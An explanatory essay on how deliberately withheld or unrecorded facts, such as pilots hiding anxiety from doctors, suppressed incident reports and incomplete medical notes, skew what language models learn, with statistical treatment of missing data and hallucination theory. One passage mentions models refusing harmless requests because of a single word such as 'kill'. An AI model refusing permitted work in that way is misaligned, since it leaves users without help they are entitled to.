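# How deliberately unrecorded knowledge distorts what language models learn about the world

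## What goes unrecorded, and how a language model forms beliefs from the rest

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Most of what it learns about medicine, business or accidents therefore comes from what people wrote down and released. People leave out a good deal, some of it on purpose because a written record could lead to somebody losing a job or a lawsuit. A model trained on the rest can end up confidently wrong about the world.

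Withholding from doctors has been measured unusually well among airline pilots. A European airline pilot needs a medical certificate that an approved doctor renews every year, and anxiety and depressive disorders are grounds for suspending it. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,220 anonymous questionnaires that members of the main French pilots' union filled in during autumn 2022. Of these pilots, 346 (28.3%) said they had hidden psychological symptoms from the examining doctor for fear of losing the certificate. Withholding was more common among pilots who scored higher on a standard anxiety screening scale. In the highest band, 83 of the 122 who answered the question had withheld something, compared with 184 of 693 pilots with no anxiety symptoms. The respondents were volunteers and a screening scale is not a diagnosis,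 so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the doctors' files are evidently least complete for the pilots with the most anxiety symptoms.

Deliberate non-recording means keeping a known fact out of accessible text on purpose, by not writing it down, sealing it or redacting it. The recording rate is the share of events of a given kind that end up in text someone could use to train a model. Among these pilots, probably no more than a third of cases of serious anxiety even reached a doctor's file, and those files are confidential. Statisticians call such gaps missing not at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed.

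Facts can also be missing for reasons other than deliberate omission, and these gaps look much the same from outside. Most often, the fact is too obvious to mention, such as that a colleague breathed all afternoon. Some skills are hard to put into words, so a pilot who lands well in a crosswind would happily explain how but mostly can't. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire "tacit knowledge", but there the philosophical term refers to structure inside the model that explains its behaviour, which has no bearing on whether anybody withheld anything. Some facts are missing because nobody knows them, such as an illness that no doctor has diagnosed. Sometimes a model has learned a fact but doesn't state it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe models that refuse harmless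 requests because of a single word such as "kill". Such refusals come from how developers trained the model to answer, and they don't show what the training text contained.

People can keep information out of the record by choosing not to learn it. *Understanding Pilots' Perceptions of Mental Health Issues*, based on interviews with airline pilots in the United States, raises the possibility that some examiners lead pilots towards the "right" answers to keep them flying. An examiner who does this deliberately avoids learning about problems the pilot might otherwise disclose.

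### Where a fact can drop out

A fact can fail to reach a model at several points, and the point matters because it decides whether anyone could still recover it.

Knowledge can first go missing because nobody writes it down, as with the pilots. Sometimes a different record takes its place. In *The invisible body work of 'last responders'*, a pathologist from a Southeast Asian country described families who press the certifying doctor to conceal a suicide. If the doctor gives in, the death certificate presumably lists some other cause, which is worse than having no record.

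Other facts are written down but kept from the public, as with settled complaints, redacted pages, and the "file drawer", researchers' name for completed studies, mostly with null results, that nobody publishes. The American antitrust case against Google shows one company limiting the record in several ways. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*, Google advised employees to avoid words such as "markets" in their communications, so some things were never written down. It did not preserve chats beyond 24 hours unless someone switched the history on, and it kept that policy after receiving a notice to preserve documents. It also trained staff to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive issues so that they would count as privileged. Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records on that ground, then produced them after a review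 found that they were not privileged. A review can recover withheld records, but not what employees never wrote down, which survives only in memory, if at all.

Text can also be published and later disappear. Good examples of deliberate removal are hard to find in the research on training data. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note that several images in LAION, a large public collection of web pictures and captions, were no longer available by July 2025. They give no reason, and ordinary link rot would explain it. Whatever the cause, a model trained before a removal may retain information that is missing from a later model's training data. Finally, a developer may filter a document out of the training data before training starts, for instance because it describes how to make a pathogen.

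### From text to belief

A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from a large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Given "The doctor declared the pilot", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next, say "fit", gets a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this over an enormous number of passages and never compares them with the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a model that approximates the distribution of the text.

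A model's belief in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim, which a researcher can read from its token probabilities or its stated answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model gives claims a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are true. If only 50% were true, the model would be overconfident.

Checking a model's claims against the records it learned from won't reveal what those records leave out. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 pilots have a serious anxiety disorder and that 40 of the 120 tell the doctor, which is roughly the French pattern. A model trained on the doctors' files, and knowing nothing else about a pilot, would put the chance of the disorder at 4%, or 40 in 1,000. That estimate is perfectly calibrated to the files, but the true rate among the pilots is 12%, three times as high. Training on more files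 from the same doctors would only reinforce that estimate.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretrained models tend to be well calibrated, in the sense that their probabilities match their training text. They also show that such models must make mistakes about arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model can't learn a birthday that is missing from the corpus either, but it has some 365 candidate dates and no reason to prefer any of them, so it can have low confidence in its answer. A concealed illness leaves a file that looks like a healthy person's, so the text supports a definite but wrong answer.

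Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how a model answers, including what it declines to say. This stage can disturb calibration for reasons unrelated to gaps in the record. Kalai and colleagues note that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a developer who optimises for test scores rewards guessing. Hu and colleagues cite results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where every model tested stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. They add that post-training often skews token probabilities, and that these can disagree with the probabilities a model states. For example, a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will repeat that figure correctly but generate flips from probabilities that don't match it. An overconfident answer about pilots' health could therefore come from missing records, post-training or the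 method of measurement, and researchers have to separate these causes before they can attribute the overconfidence to missing records.

Post-training also only partly corrects biases learned in pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examines cases where models keep giving the same answer to questions that have many valid ones. It calls a bias deep if the answer persists when the question changes form. In Olmo-3-7B, a model with publicly released versions from each training stage, most of the deep bias was already present after pretraining, and additional fine-tuning reduced it by only 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for shallow bias. The study did not look at hidden facts, but if a gap in the corpus produces a belief that is deep in this sense, developers should not count on later training to remove it.

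### Reporting bias since 2013

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them, whatever the cause. Gordon and Van Durme named it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), before today's language models existed. Programs of the time gathered general knowledge by counting how often statements appeared in text, and the paper showed that these counts could be badly misleading. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time". Motorcycles in the United States crashed 101,474 times in 2006 and aeroplanes 83 times, yet the text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

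Gordon and Van Durme had innocent causes in mind. Speakers leave out what listeners already know, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a maxim of conversation, and they dwell on what interests people. Gordon and Van Durme do not propose secrecy as a cause. They come closest when they mention the stigma of losing in an aside about races. "Won the race" outnumbers "lost the race" six to one, although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

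Colour became the standard test because anyone can check an object's colour. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours, and compared the answers with word counts. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". Writers attached a colour to about 6% of mentions of objects that have one typical colour, and to 20% of mentions of objects, such as shirts, that come in any colour. Colour estimates from the language models of the day (GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT) correlated more strongly with the word counts than with the human judgments.

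A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the same test on much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* Guessing from word counts alone gives the most typical colour for 36.3% of objects. With five worked examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 64.9%, and both PaLM and the largest GPT-3 passed 80% on single-coloured objects, where the bias ought to hurt most. Without the examples, PaLM reached only 42.6%. As models grew, their answers moved towards human judgment and, past a certain size, away from the word counts. But the counts covered only colours right beside the object's name, so a larger model may simply have made better use of longer passages in which somebody did describe a ripe banana. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to "certain types" of reporting bias, which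 seems right.

Results for everyday events were more mixed. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that models assign to paired sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher. They less consistently favored a nanny tutoring a boy over a boy tutoring a nanny, where both events are possible but only the first is common. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test on 35 models that had been pretrained but not trained further. Each pair contained an impossible event with a related word and a possible event with an unrelated word, such as a car "given a parking ticket by the brake" or "by the explorer". Across the full set of these pairs, no model did better than chance, and larger models often did worse than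 smaller ones.

Part of that failure may be due to the measurement. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the models' internal activations instead of their output. They took pairs of sentences, such as one about chilling a drink with ice and one about chilling it with fire, averaged the differences between the activations, and used the resulting direction to sort new pairs. In models with at least two billion parameters, this matched or beat sentence probability throughout, sometimes by a wide margin, which suggests that a model can represent a distinction that its word probabilities reflect less clearly.

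Reporting bias still affects models in 2026, at least those that learn from pictures and captions. Kamath and colleagues excluded colour, which they considered such models able to handle, and studied what captions leave out: position, number, time order and what is absent from the scene. They estimate that only 0.1% of LAION captions contain usable information about where one object is relative to another. They tested 32 versions of one model family with different amounts of data and computation. More of either didn't improve results on position or time order, improved negation very little, and improved counting somewhat. The strongest commercial models in the study, all since superseded, scored far better on most of these tasks, but GPT-4o chose the right caption containing "not" only 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

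Learning the typical case now also causes errors. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models on pictures of counterintuitive objects, and most scored around 30% on questions about colour. Whereas the models of 2021 got bananas wrong because they followed the books, the newer ones apparently go wrong because they give more weight to what is usual than to what is in the picture.

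### Why hidden facts are harder than obvious ones

The larger models in the colour studies probably worked out what people left unsaid through a mechanism that depends on nobody having hidden the information. Nobody had hidden anything in these studies, so they don't show that enough text would let a model fill gaps people created deliberately.

Obvious facts leave many traces in text because people rely on them when they talk about other things. Gordon and Van Durme list several forms these traces take. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. "The tree had no branches" is worth saying only because trees usually have them. A model that predicts such sentences well has learned the unstated facts behind them.

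Models can also infer a fact from scattered traces when no single document states it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an invented "City 50337", which had the coordinates of Paris. None of these documents named Paris or gave a distance to any city within 2,000 kilometres of it. Afterwards, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its food. This took about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, and the ability was unreliable across the full set of tasks. The distances were also all correct for Paris, apart from some added noise.

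Someone who conceals a fact also has a motive to remove or alter other evidence of it. Percheron and colleagues note that pilots under-report both their symptoms and their psychiatric medication to the examiner, so the file also lacks the prescription that might have revealed the illness. Google's staff were supposed to avoid both documents and individual words that might give something away. A model then has few clues, and those may point towards the innocent explanation.

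Silence also means something different in the two cases. Writers mention it when a man has only one leg, so a reader can fairly infer two legs from an unremarkable description. This is an argument from silence, the inference that something did not happen because no record of it turned up, and it works when people would have recorded the exception. It fails for pilots' anxiety because the exception is what stays out of the file. A gap can still be a clue for a reader who knows how it arose. If a doctor never ordered a test, for example, that suggests the doctor was not worried. Statisticians call this informative missingness. But the reader needs to know the habits of whoever kept the record, and the record seldom describes them.

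Asking people for unrecorded information won't be enough if they would be penalized for giving it, because somebody has to remove the penalty first. When Kamath and colleagues told annotators to mention what was absent from a picture, usable negations rose from 2 to 52 in every 100 captions, but the annotators had no reason to refuse. Of the French pilots, 659 (54%) said they would declare their symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career, and 188 said they would not even then.

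Hidden facts do leak. The anonymous survey is published text, and a model trained on it has some reason to doubt a clean medical file. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* traces about 5% of fatal accidents in American general aviation in 2015 to health problems that the pilot had not reported, and describes that figure as probably too low. But much of what leaks becomes public because something went wrong. The Germanwings copilot had not told his airline about his depression, which became public knowledge after he crashed an airliner in March 2015. Pilots who kept quiet about similar symptoms and landed safely for thirty years have left no comparable record. A model that learns about concealed illness from accident reports could overestimate its danger while still underestimating how common it is.

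## What statistical theory says about beliefs learned from incomplete records

Much of what statisticians have learned about missing data also applies to language models. Their methods show how wrong a belief drawn from an incomplete record can be. They also show what someone would need to know to correct it, which the record itself usually doesn't contain.

A hypothetical company has had 1,000 safety incidents, 100 severe and 900 mild. Its managers write up 50% of the mild incidents but only 5% of the severe ones, because severe incidents lead to lawsuits. A language model learns about the incidents from these write-ups.

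### Rubin's three classes

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin argued that anyone analysing incomplete data should consider how it became incomplete. Until then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that gaps arose entirely by chance. Statisticians now sort gaps into three classes that grew out of Rubin's paper.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the values. Suppose the managers had written up every incident, and a burst pipe then ruined whichever half of the reports lay on the bottom shelf. About 10% of the surviving reports would still describe severe incidents. The company would have less data, but its estimate of the share of incidents that are severe would not be biased.

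The confusing term "missing at random" means that the chance of a gap depends only on things the analyst can see. Suppose the company has two sites with 500 incidents each, of which 80 were severe at the northern site and 20 at the southern one. The northern site is short of clerks and writes up 10% of its incidents, while the southern site writes up 50%, both regardless of severity. The files then hold 50 northern reports, 8 of them severe, and 250 southern reports, 10 of them severe. Overall, 6% of the reports are severe, which is too low. But an analyst who knows that each site had 500 incidents can average the northern 16% and the southern 4% to get the correct 10%.

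The third class is missing not at random, like the gaps in the French pilots' medical files. The company's managers create such gaps when they omit incidents for being severe. Sorting the reports by site or month wouldn't help, since severe incidents would be under-represented in every group.

In symbols, let Y be all the values, Y_obs the ones that somebody recorded, and R the pattern of which values are present. The three classes are then:

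- missing completely at random: P(R | Y) = P(R)
- missing at random: P(R | Y) = P(R | Y_obs)
- missing not at random: P(R | Y) still depends on the unrecorded part of Y

Sensitive facts usually fall in the third class, since people hide them because of their content. But people can also deliberately leave facts unrecorded for other reasons. If the company's lawyers discouraged written reports at any site involved in a land dispute, the gaps would depend on the site, and an analyst could correct for them as above.

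*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* explains that the second class matters because it is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps and still draw correct conclusions. Researchers have not always defined the condition the same way. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that Rubin's definition covers only the gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. For example, if the company's managers happened to write up every incident one year, that year's data would satisfy Rubin's definition, but the managers' habits could still distort the next year's data.

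Unlike most statistical data sets, text also doesn't show where information is missing. A person who skips a survey question leaves a blank, so the analyst can count the missing answers. But if nobody writes up an incident, there is no blank to count, and a model trained on the company's 455 reports can't learn from them that there were 545 other incidents.

### Right about the documents, wrong about the company

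Of the 455 reports, 5 describe severe incidents (5% of 100) and 450 describe mild ones (50% of 900). Severe incidents therefore make up 1.1% of the reports but 10% of all incidents. Like the model trained on the pilots' files, a model that answers 1.1% is perfectly calibrated to the documents but wrong about the world, in this case underestimating the true share by a factor of nine.

Training on this text would move even a model that started with the right answer, 10%, towards the wrong one, 1.1%. The standard training procedure penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Averaged over the 455 reports, the penalty is about 0.060 for a model that answers 1.1% and 0.130 for one that answers 10%. Kalai and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. If simple rescaling would bring a model's probabilities into line with the text, it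 would also reduce the penalty, so training has not yet reached its minimum.

More text of the same kind makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 45,500 reports from a hundred such companies, a conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.0% to 1.2%. The interval accounts only for random sampling variation among written reports, so it leaves out the main source of error.

### Undoing the distortion when the recording rates are known

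Someone who knows how often managers write up each kind of incident can recover the true share of severe incidents. The calculation is easiest with odds, the number of severe incidents for each mild one. The odds in the text are 5 to 450, or 1 to 90. Because managers recorded 5% of severe incidents and 50% of mild ones, these odds are one tenth of the true odds. Multiplying them by ten gives 1 to 9, or one severe incident in every ten.

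This calculation needs only the ratio of the two rates. If the managers wrote up 1% of severe incidents and 10% of mild ones, the text would be a fifth as long, but the odds and the correction would be the same. But the ratio has to be about right. An analyst who thought mild incidents were five times as likely to be written up would get 5.3%, and one who thought they were twenty times as likely would get 18.2%.

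The same arithmetic can produce an overestimate. Suppose only journalists write about the company, and they cover 50% of its severe incidents and 5% of its mild ones. The text then contains 50 severe and 45 mild incidents, so the severe share is 53%. The plane crashes that Gordon and Van Durme counted follow this pattern. A gap in the record can therefore make a model too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on whether the people who write have more reason to hide bad events or to publicise them.

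Both patterns can occur in the same body of text, and the total can then look right by accident. For example, suppose two companies have the same true record, but one is known only through its secretive managers and the other only through journalists. Together they yield 55 severe and 495 mild reports, so exactly 10% are severe. A model could pass a test of overall accuracy on these two companies and still rate the secretive one almost fifty times as safe as the other, measured by the share of incidents that are severe.

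Sometimes the analyst wants to know something else about the incidents, such as how many of them involved tired staff. He, Wang and Li (2025) study this kind of problem in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, using a simulated drug trial. Half of the patients in the population are severely ill, but the trial admits severely ill patients with a probability of 70% and mildly ill ones with a probability of 30%, so it contains too many severe cases. To correct for this, the analyst calculates the result separately for severe and mild patients, then weights each result by that group's share of the population, which has to come from an unbiased outside source.

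Suppose that at the company, 3 of the 5 severe reports and 90 of the 450 mild ones mention fatigue, or about 20% of all reports. If an outside count shows that 10% of incidents are severe, weighting the two groups by their true shares gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%. This estimate is sound only if, among severe incidents, the managers were no more likely to hide those that involved fatigue. If fatigue makes the company liable, they probably were. Five reports are also very few to base a percentage on.

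### Worst-case bounds

Often nobody outside the company knows the recording rates. Suppose an analyst knows only that there were 1,000 incidents and that 5 of the 455 reported ones were severe. The true share of severe incidents could be anywhere from 0.5%, if the other 545 were all mild, to 55%, if they were all severe. The analyst cannot narrow this range from the data without an assumption about the missing cases.

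The economist Charles Manski has built much of his work on ranges of this kind. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the point that inference always requires assumptions about the population and about how the sample came about. Stronger assumptions give narrower answers, but fewer people will believe them. Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". An analyst of the company's files could add assumptions one at a time:

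| Assumption about the managers | Severe share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% to 55% |
| They are no more likely to write up a severe incident than a mild one | 1.1% to 55% |
| They also write up at least 2% of severe incidents | 1.1% to 25% |
| They are exactly one tenth as likely to write up a severe incident as a mild one | 10% |

Most people who know how companies behave would accept the assumption in the second row, which requires only a very mild suspicion of the managers. Under that assumption, the model's answer of 1.1% is the lowest possible figure. The last row gives a single number, but somebody would have to find out the ratio first.

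Even the widest of these ranges relies on the total of 1,000 incidents. A model that learns only from the reports doesn't have that total. If there had been 100,000 incidents and the same 455 reports, the severe share could be anything from 0.005% to 99.6%.

### Why the reports can't reveal what kind of gap they have

The reports themselves contain no statistical sign that managers were holding back severe incidents. Suppose two analysts read the 455 reports and know there were 1,000 incidents. One assumes that the 545 unwritten incidents were like the written ones, so about 6 of them were severe. The other assumes that managers concealed severe incidents and thinks 95 of the 545 were severe. Both accounts fit the reports perfectly, so rereading the reports will not settle which is right.

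Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved, in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, that any model in which the gaps depend on the missing values has a counterpart that assumes the data are missing at random and fits the observed data exactly as well. The two models make different predictions about what is missing. Once fitted to the data, the original model has two parts. The first describes the observed values and how often each pattern of gaps occurs. The second predicts the missing values from the observed ones, and nobody can check it against the data because those values are missing. The proof keeps the first part and replaces the second with the prediction that follows from assuming the data are missing at random.

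Statisticians can test whether values are missing at random, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if one already accepts a particular family of models, a choice the data cannot fully verify. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021), which deals with health surveys, also states that nobody can determine from a data set whether its values are missing at random.

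Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey that the Slovenian government ran in late 1990, a month before a vote on independence from Yugoslavia. It asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote, since the government would count staying at home as a No. About a quarter of the 2,074 respondents answered "don't know" to at least one of these questions. Treating all the missing answers as No puts the Yes share at 69.4%, and treating them all as Yes puts it at 90.4%. Dropping the people who said "don't know" gives about 93%, which is higher than the share obtained by treating every missing answer as Yes.

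Estimates from more elaborate models also varied. Nine models from one family, which made different assumptions about who says "don't know", gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Two analyses that assumed the answers were missing at random gave 88.3% and 89.2%. The figure in the actual vote was 88.5%.

Assuming that data are missing at random worked very well in Slovenia, and Molenberghs and colleagues take this as evidence that it is a sensible main approach. That may be good advice for many surveys, but not for the company, where the same assumption leads back to 1.1%. An undecided voter has some reason to be evasive, but probably less than a manager who expects a lawsuit. The vote showed which assumption had worked, and nothing in the survey could have shown this.

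Deciding between the two explanations takes information from outside the record. The vote was an unusually good example of such information because it counted everybody. For the company, an auditor could pick 50 of the 545 unwritten incidents at random and ask the staff about them. The auditor should find about nine severe incidents if the managers had been hiding them, and at most one if the unwritten incidents were like the written ones. This works only if the staff are willing to talk.

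A second record that people keep for other reasons can serve the same purpose. Injured workers may file insurance claims whether or not a manager writes a report, so the claims would give a separate count of severe incidents. But if the company pays injured workers to keep quiet, the same incidents will be missing from both records, and the two will agree but both be wrong. In practice, correction depends on finding a source that does not omit incidents for the same reasons as the original record.

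### How much silence tells you

The example so far concerns how common severe incidents are. People also want to know whether a particular event happened, and often their only evidence is the absence of any report. How strongly that absence counts against the event depends on how likely a report would have been if the event had happened, and we can calculate this with Bayes' rule.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain plant had a severe incident last year, then searches and finds no report of one. Assume that no reports are false. Out of 1,000 plants like this one, 200 had an incident and 800 did not. If one incident in ten is published, 180 of the 200 plants with incidents have no report, and neither do the 800 plants without incidents. The chance that a plant with no report had an incident is then 180/980, or about 18%. If nine incidents in ten are published,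 only 20 of the 200 plants have no report, and the chance falls to 20/820, or about 2%.

With p for the initial probability and r for the share of events that somebody publishes, the general formula is:

P(event | no report) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

At the example company, where managers write up 5% of severe incidents, the answer is 19%, so the outsider has learned almost nothing from the search. The argument from silence is therefore sound for plane crashes and nearly worthless for matters that companies settle privately, even though an empty search result looks the same in both cases.

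Anyone who estimates r, the share of incidents that people report, from published cases will badly overestimate it. Somebody wrote down every incident in a language model's training text, so an estimate based on those incidents alone would put r at 100% and treat the absence of a report as proof that nothing happened. Late disclosures partly correct this error. When a court case reveals an incident that a company had kept secret for ten years, the text then contains evidence that such incidents can go unreported. But these cases are also a selected sample, since many secrets never reach a court.

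Silence from several independent sources is stronger evidence that there was no incident than silence from one. If ten newspapers each had a 10% chance of learning about the incident and printing it, and found their stories separately, the chance that none of them would report it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. Their silence then lowers the probability of an incident from 20% to 8%. If all ten rely on the plant's press office, they count as one source, and the probability falls only to 18%.

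A missing record can even raise the probability that an event happened. Suppose the plant publishes a monthly safety bulletin, which appears in 90% of ordinary months but in only 40% of months with a severe incident, because the lawyers hold it back. If the chance of a severe incident in a given month is again 20%, a missing bulletin raises it to 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 60%. This is informative missingness, and a reader can use it only if they know that the plant normally publishes a bulletin. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models draw such inferences.

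### Facts seen once and facts never written

The rule about birthdays that appear only once comes from the best-known statistical theory of why language models make things up. That theory does not cover hidden facts.

The theory builds on a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good for estimating how much a sample has missed. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. Suppose someone collects 300 documents about the company's incidents, and 60 of them each describe an incident that none of the others mention. The chance that the next document will describe an incident new to the collection is then about 60/300, or 20%.

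Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that a reader can't work out from a rule or from other facts. Their example is what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. If 20% of new text of this kind would contain unseen facts, a calibrated model has to give unseen statements about 20% of its probability. But it has no means of telling which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. In simplified form, the result is:

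hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small correction terms

The bound explains why models need not invent facts that appear many times, since these contribute nothing to the share seen once.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate depends on the share of facts seen only once, using simple language models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could reduce hallucination by up to 40%. Repetition makes a model overconfident about statements it has read, which leaves less probability for invented ones, but it gives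 the model no new facts.

Kalai and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". Their proof compares producing a correct answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is correct. A model's error rate at producing answers is at least about twice its error rate at judging them, minus correction terms. They also stress that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is not calibrated in the theory's sense.

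In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) looked for the simplest property that leads to hallucination. They call this property innovation, and a model has it if it gives some probability to statements that are not in its training text. A model that hallucinates must innovate, and under the theory's assumptions a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates. If there are at most 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, the probability that an innovating model hallucinates is at least 99.9%. Unlike one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, this result doesn't weaken as the training text grows. The experiments used only small models trained on customer reviews, so it's unclear how closely the rates of innovation and hallucination follow each other in modern systems.

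None of this measures what the company's managers left out. The missing mass is the chance that the next document will contain something new, and an incident that nobody will ever write about adds nothing to it. Suppose the collection grows until each of the 455 written incidents appears in several documents. No incident then appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero, although 545 incidents are still missing, 95 of them severe. Kalai and Vempala assume that every fact has some chance of being described. They note that their results would hold without this assumption, which is true of the bound, but the bound would still count only facts that might appear in text.

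The theory also defines truth by what people write. Das and Srivastava explain that it counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, and as a hallucination otherwise. By that definition, a model that correctly described one of the 95 hidden incidents would be hallucinating. If the company had published a false denial, repeating it would count as stating a fact. This simplification is reasonable for studying lunches and birthdays, which few people have a motive to lie about, but it removes the difference between the record and the world, which matters here.

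Many questions about hidden events have yes-or-no answers, which the theory also handles badly. The bound for arbitrary facts in Kalai and colleagues' paper subtracts 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. For a birthday, with 364 wrong dates, this is trivial. But "Did this plant have a severe incident last year?" has only one wrong answer, so the formula subtracts 2 from a share that can't exceed 1 and gives no information. The theory also assumes that the text gives no reason to prefer one unseen answer to another, whereas a clean file gives a reason to prefer "no".

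A developer could therefore eliminate hallucination in this sense without correcting the original error. A system that answered only from the company's 455 reports, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would still estimate that 1.1% of incidents were severe.

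## Medical records compared with what happened at the bedside

The missing incidents at the example company were easy to count because the company is imaginary. Counting real omissions requires a second source, and medicine has some of the best, since a researcher can record a visit and compare the recording with the doctor's note.

### Recorded visits

In 2020, Saul Weiner and colleagues published a study comparing physicians' notes with secret recordings of the visits. Eight trained actors, each playing one of four cases, posed as patients and saw 36 physicians. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, reports that across the study's 105 visits, the physicians left 455 findings out of their notes and wrote down 181 false ones, an average of more than four omissions and nearly two false findings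 per visit.

The actors came unannounced, so the physicians had little reason to write more careful notes than usual. But the counts don't show why a physician left something out.

In the 2024 study, Weiner and colleagues filmed 49 ordinary visits to 11 clinicians at clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, with everyone's consent. When patients brought up medical problems, only 31% of the notes fully covered them. For psychological and social problems, the figure was 45% when the patient raised the subject and 92% when the clinician did.

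This pattern looks more like inattention than deliberate omission, since a clinician who wanted to keep sensitive matters out of the file would presumably leave them out no matter who raised them. Weiner and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have failed to recognise the problem, forgotten it before writing the note, thought it was already dealt with, or given priority to something else. The study did not test these explanations. Clinicians who agree to be filmed may also have less to hide than others.

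Doctors also record some subjects far more reliably than others. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 review, includes a comparison of notes with audio recordings. The notes included 83% of blood pressure measurements, but only 31% of advice on smoking and 29% of counselling about alcohol. Embarrassment may not explain much, because the figures for smoking and alcohol are almost the same even though drinking is probably the more embarrassing subject. Doctors may record blood pressure more often because it is a number with an obvious place in the file, unlike spoken advice.

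Even unintentional gaps can badly mislead anyone who has only the notes. At the rates in that review, if doctors gave advice on smoking at half of all visits, their notes would mention it for only 16% of visits.

### Examinations that nobody saw

False entries matter here because they can hide a gap. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 visits and record the conversations. The doctors thought they were taking part in a time-and-motion study. In their notes, they documented reviewing symptoms in a median of 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, but the recordings supported a median of five. The researchers could confirm 38.5% of these entries and 53.2% of the entries for physical examinations that an observer could have seen.

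The unconfirmed examinations were mostly less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the observers did not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat.

Three of the original twelve doctors, citing privacy, withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. If their notes were the least accurate, the withdrawn data are missing not at random.

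Payment is one likely reason for the extra entries. Since 1995, Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, has tied payment to documentation, and record software can fill in standard text automatically. But some false entries are deliberate. AHRQ PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011) summarises a survey in which more than half of the physicians had engaged in questionable practices, such as writing notes on patients they had not seen. In Germany, a psychiatrist interviewed for *Psychiatrists’ perceptions of conditions and consequences* described pressure from insurers and senior doctors to make patients look "much worse" on paper than they were, because the insurer might otherwise refuse to pay.

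Recording an examination that never took place also removes the gap that might have shown it was skipped. The file looks the same whether a clinician examined the patient's ears and found them healthy or never looked at them.

### Notes that patients can read

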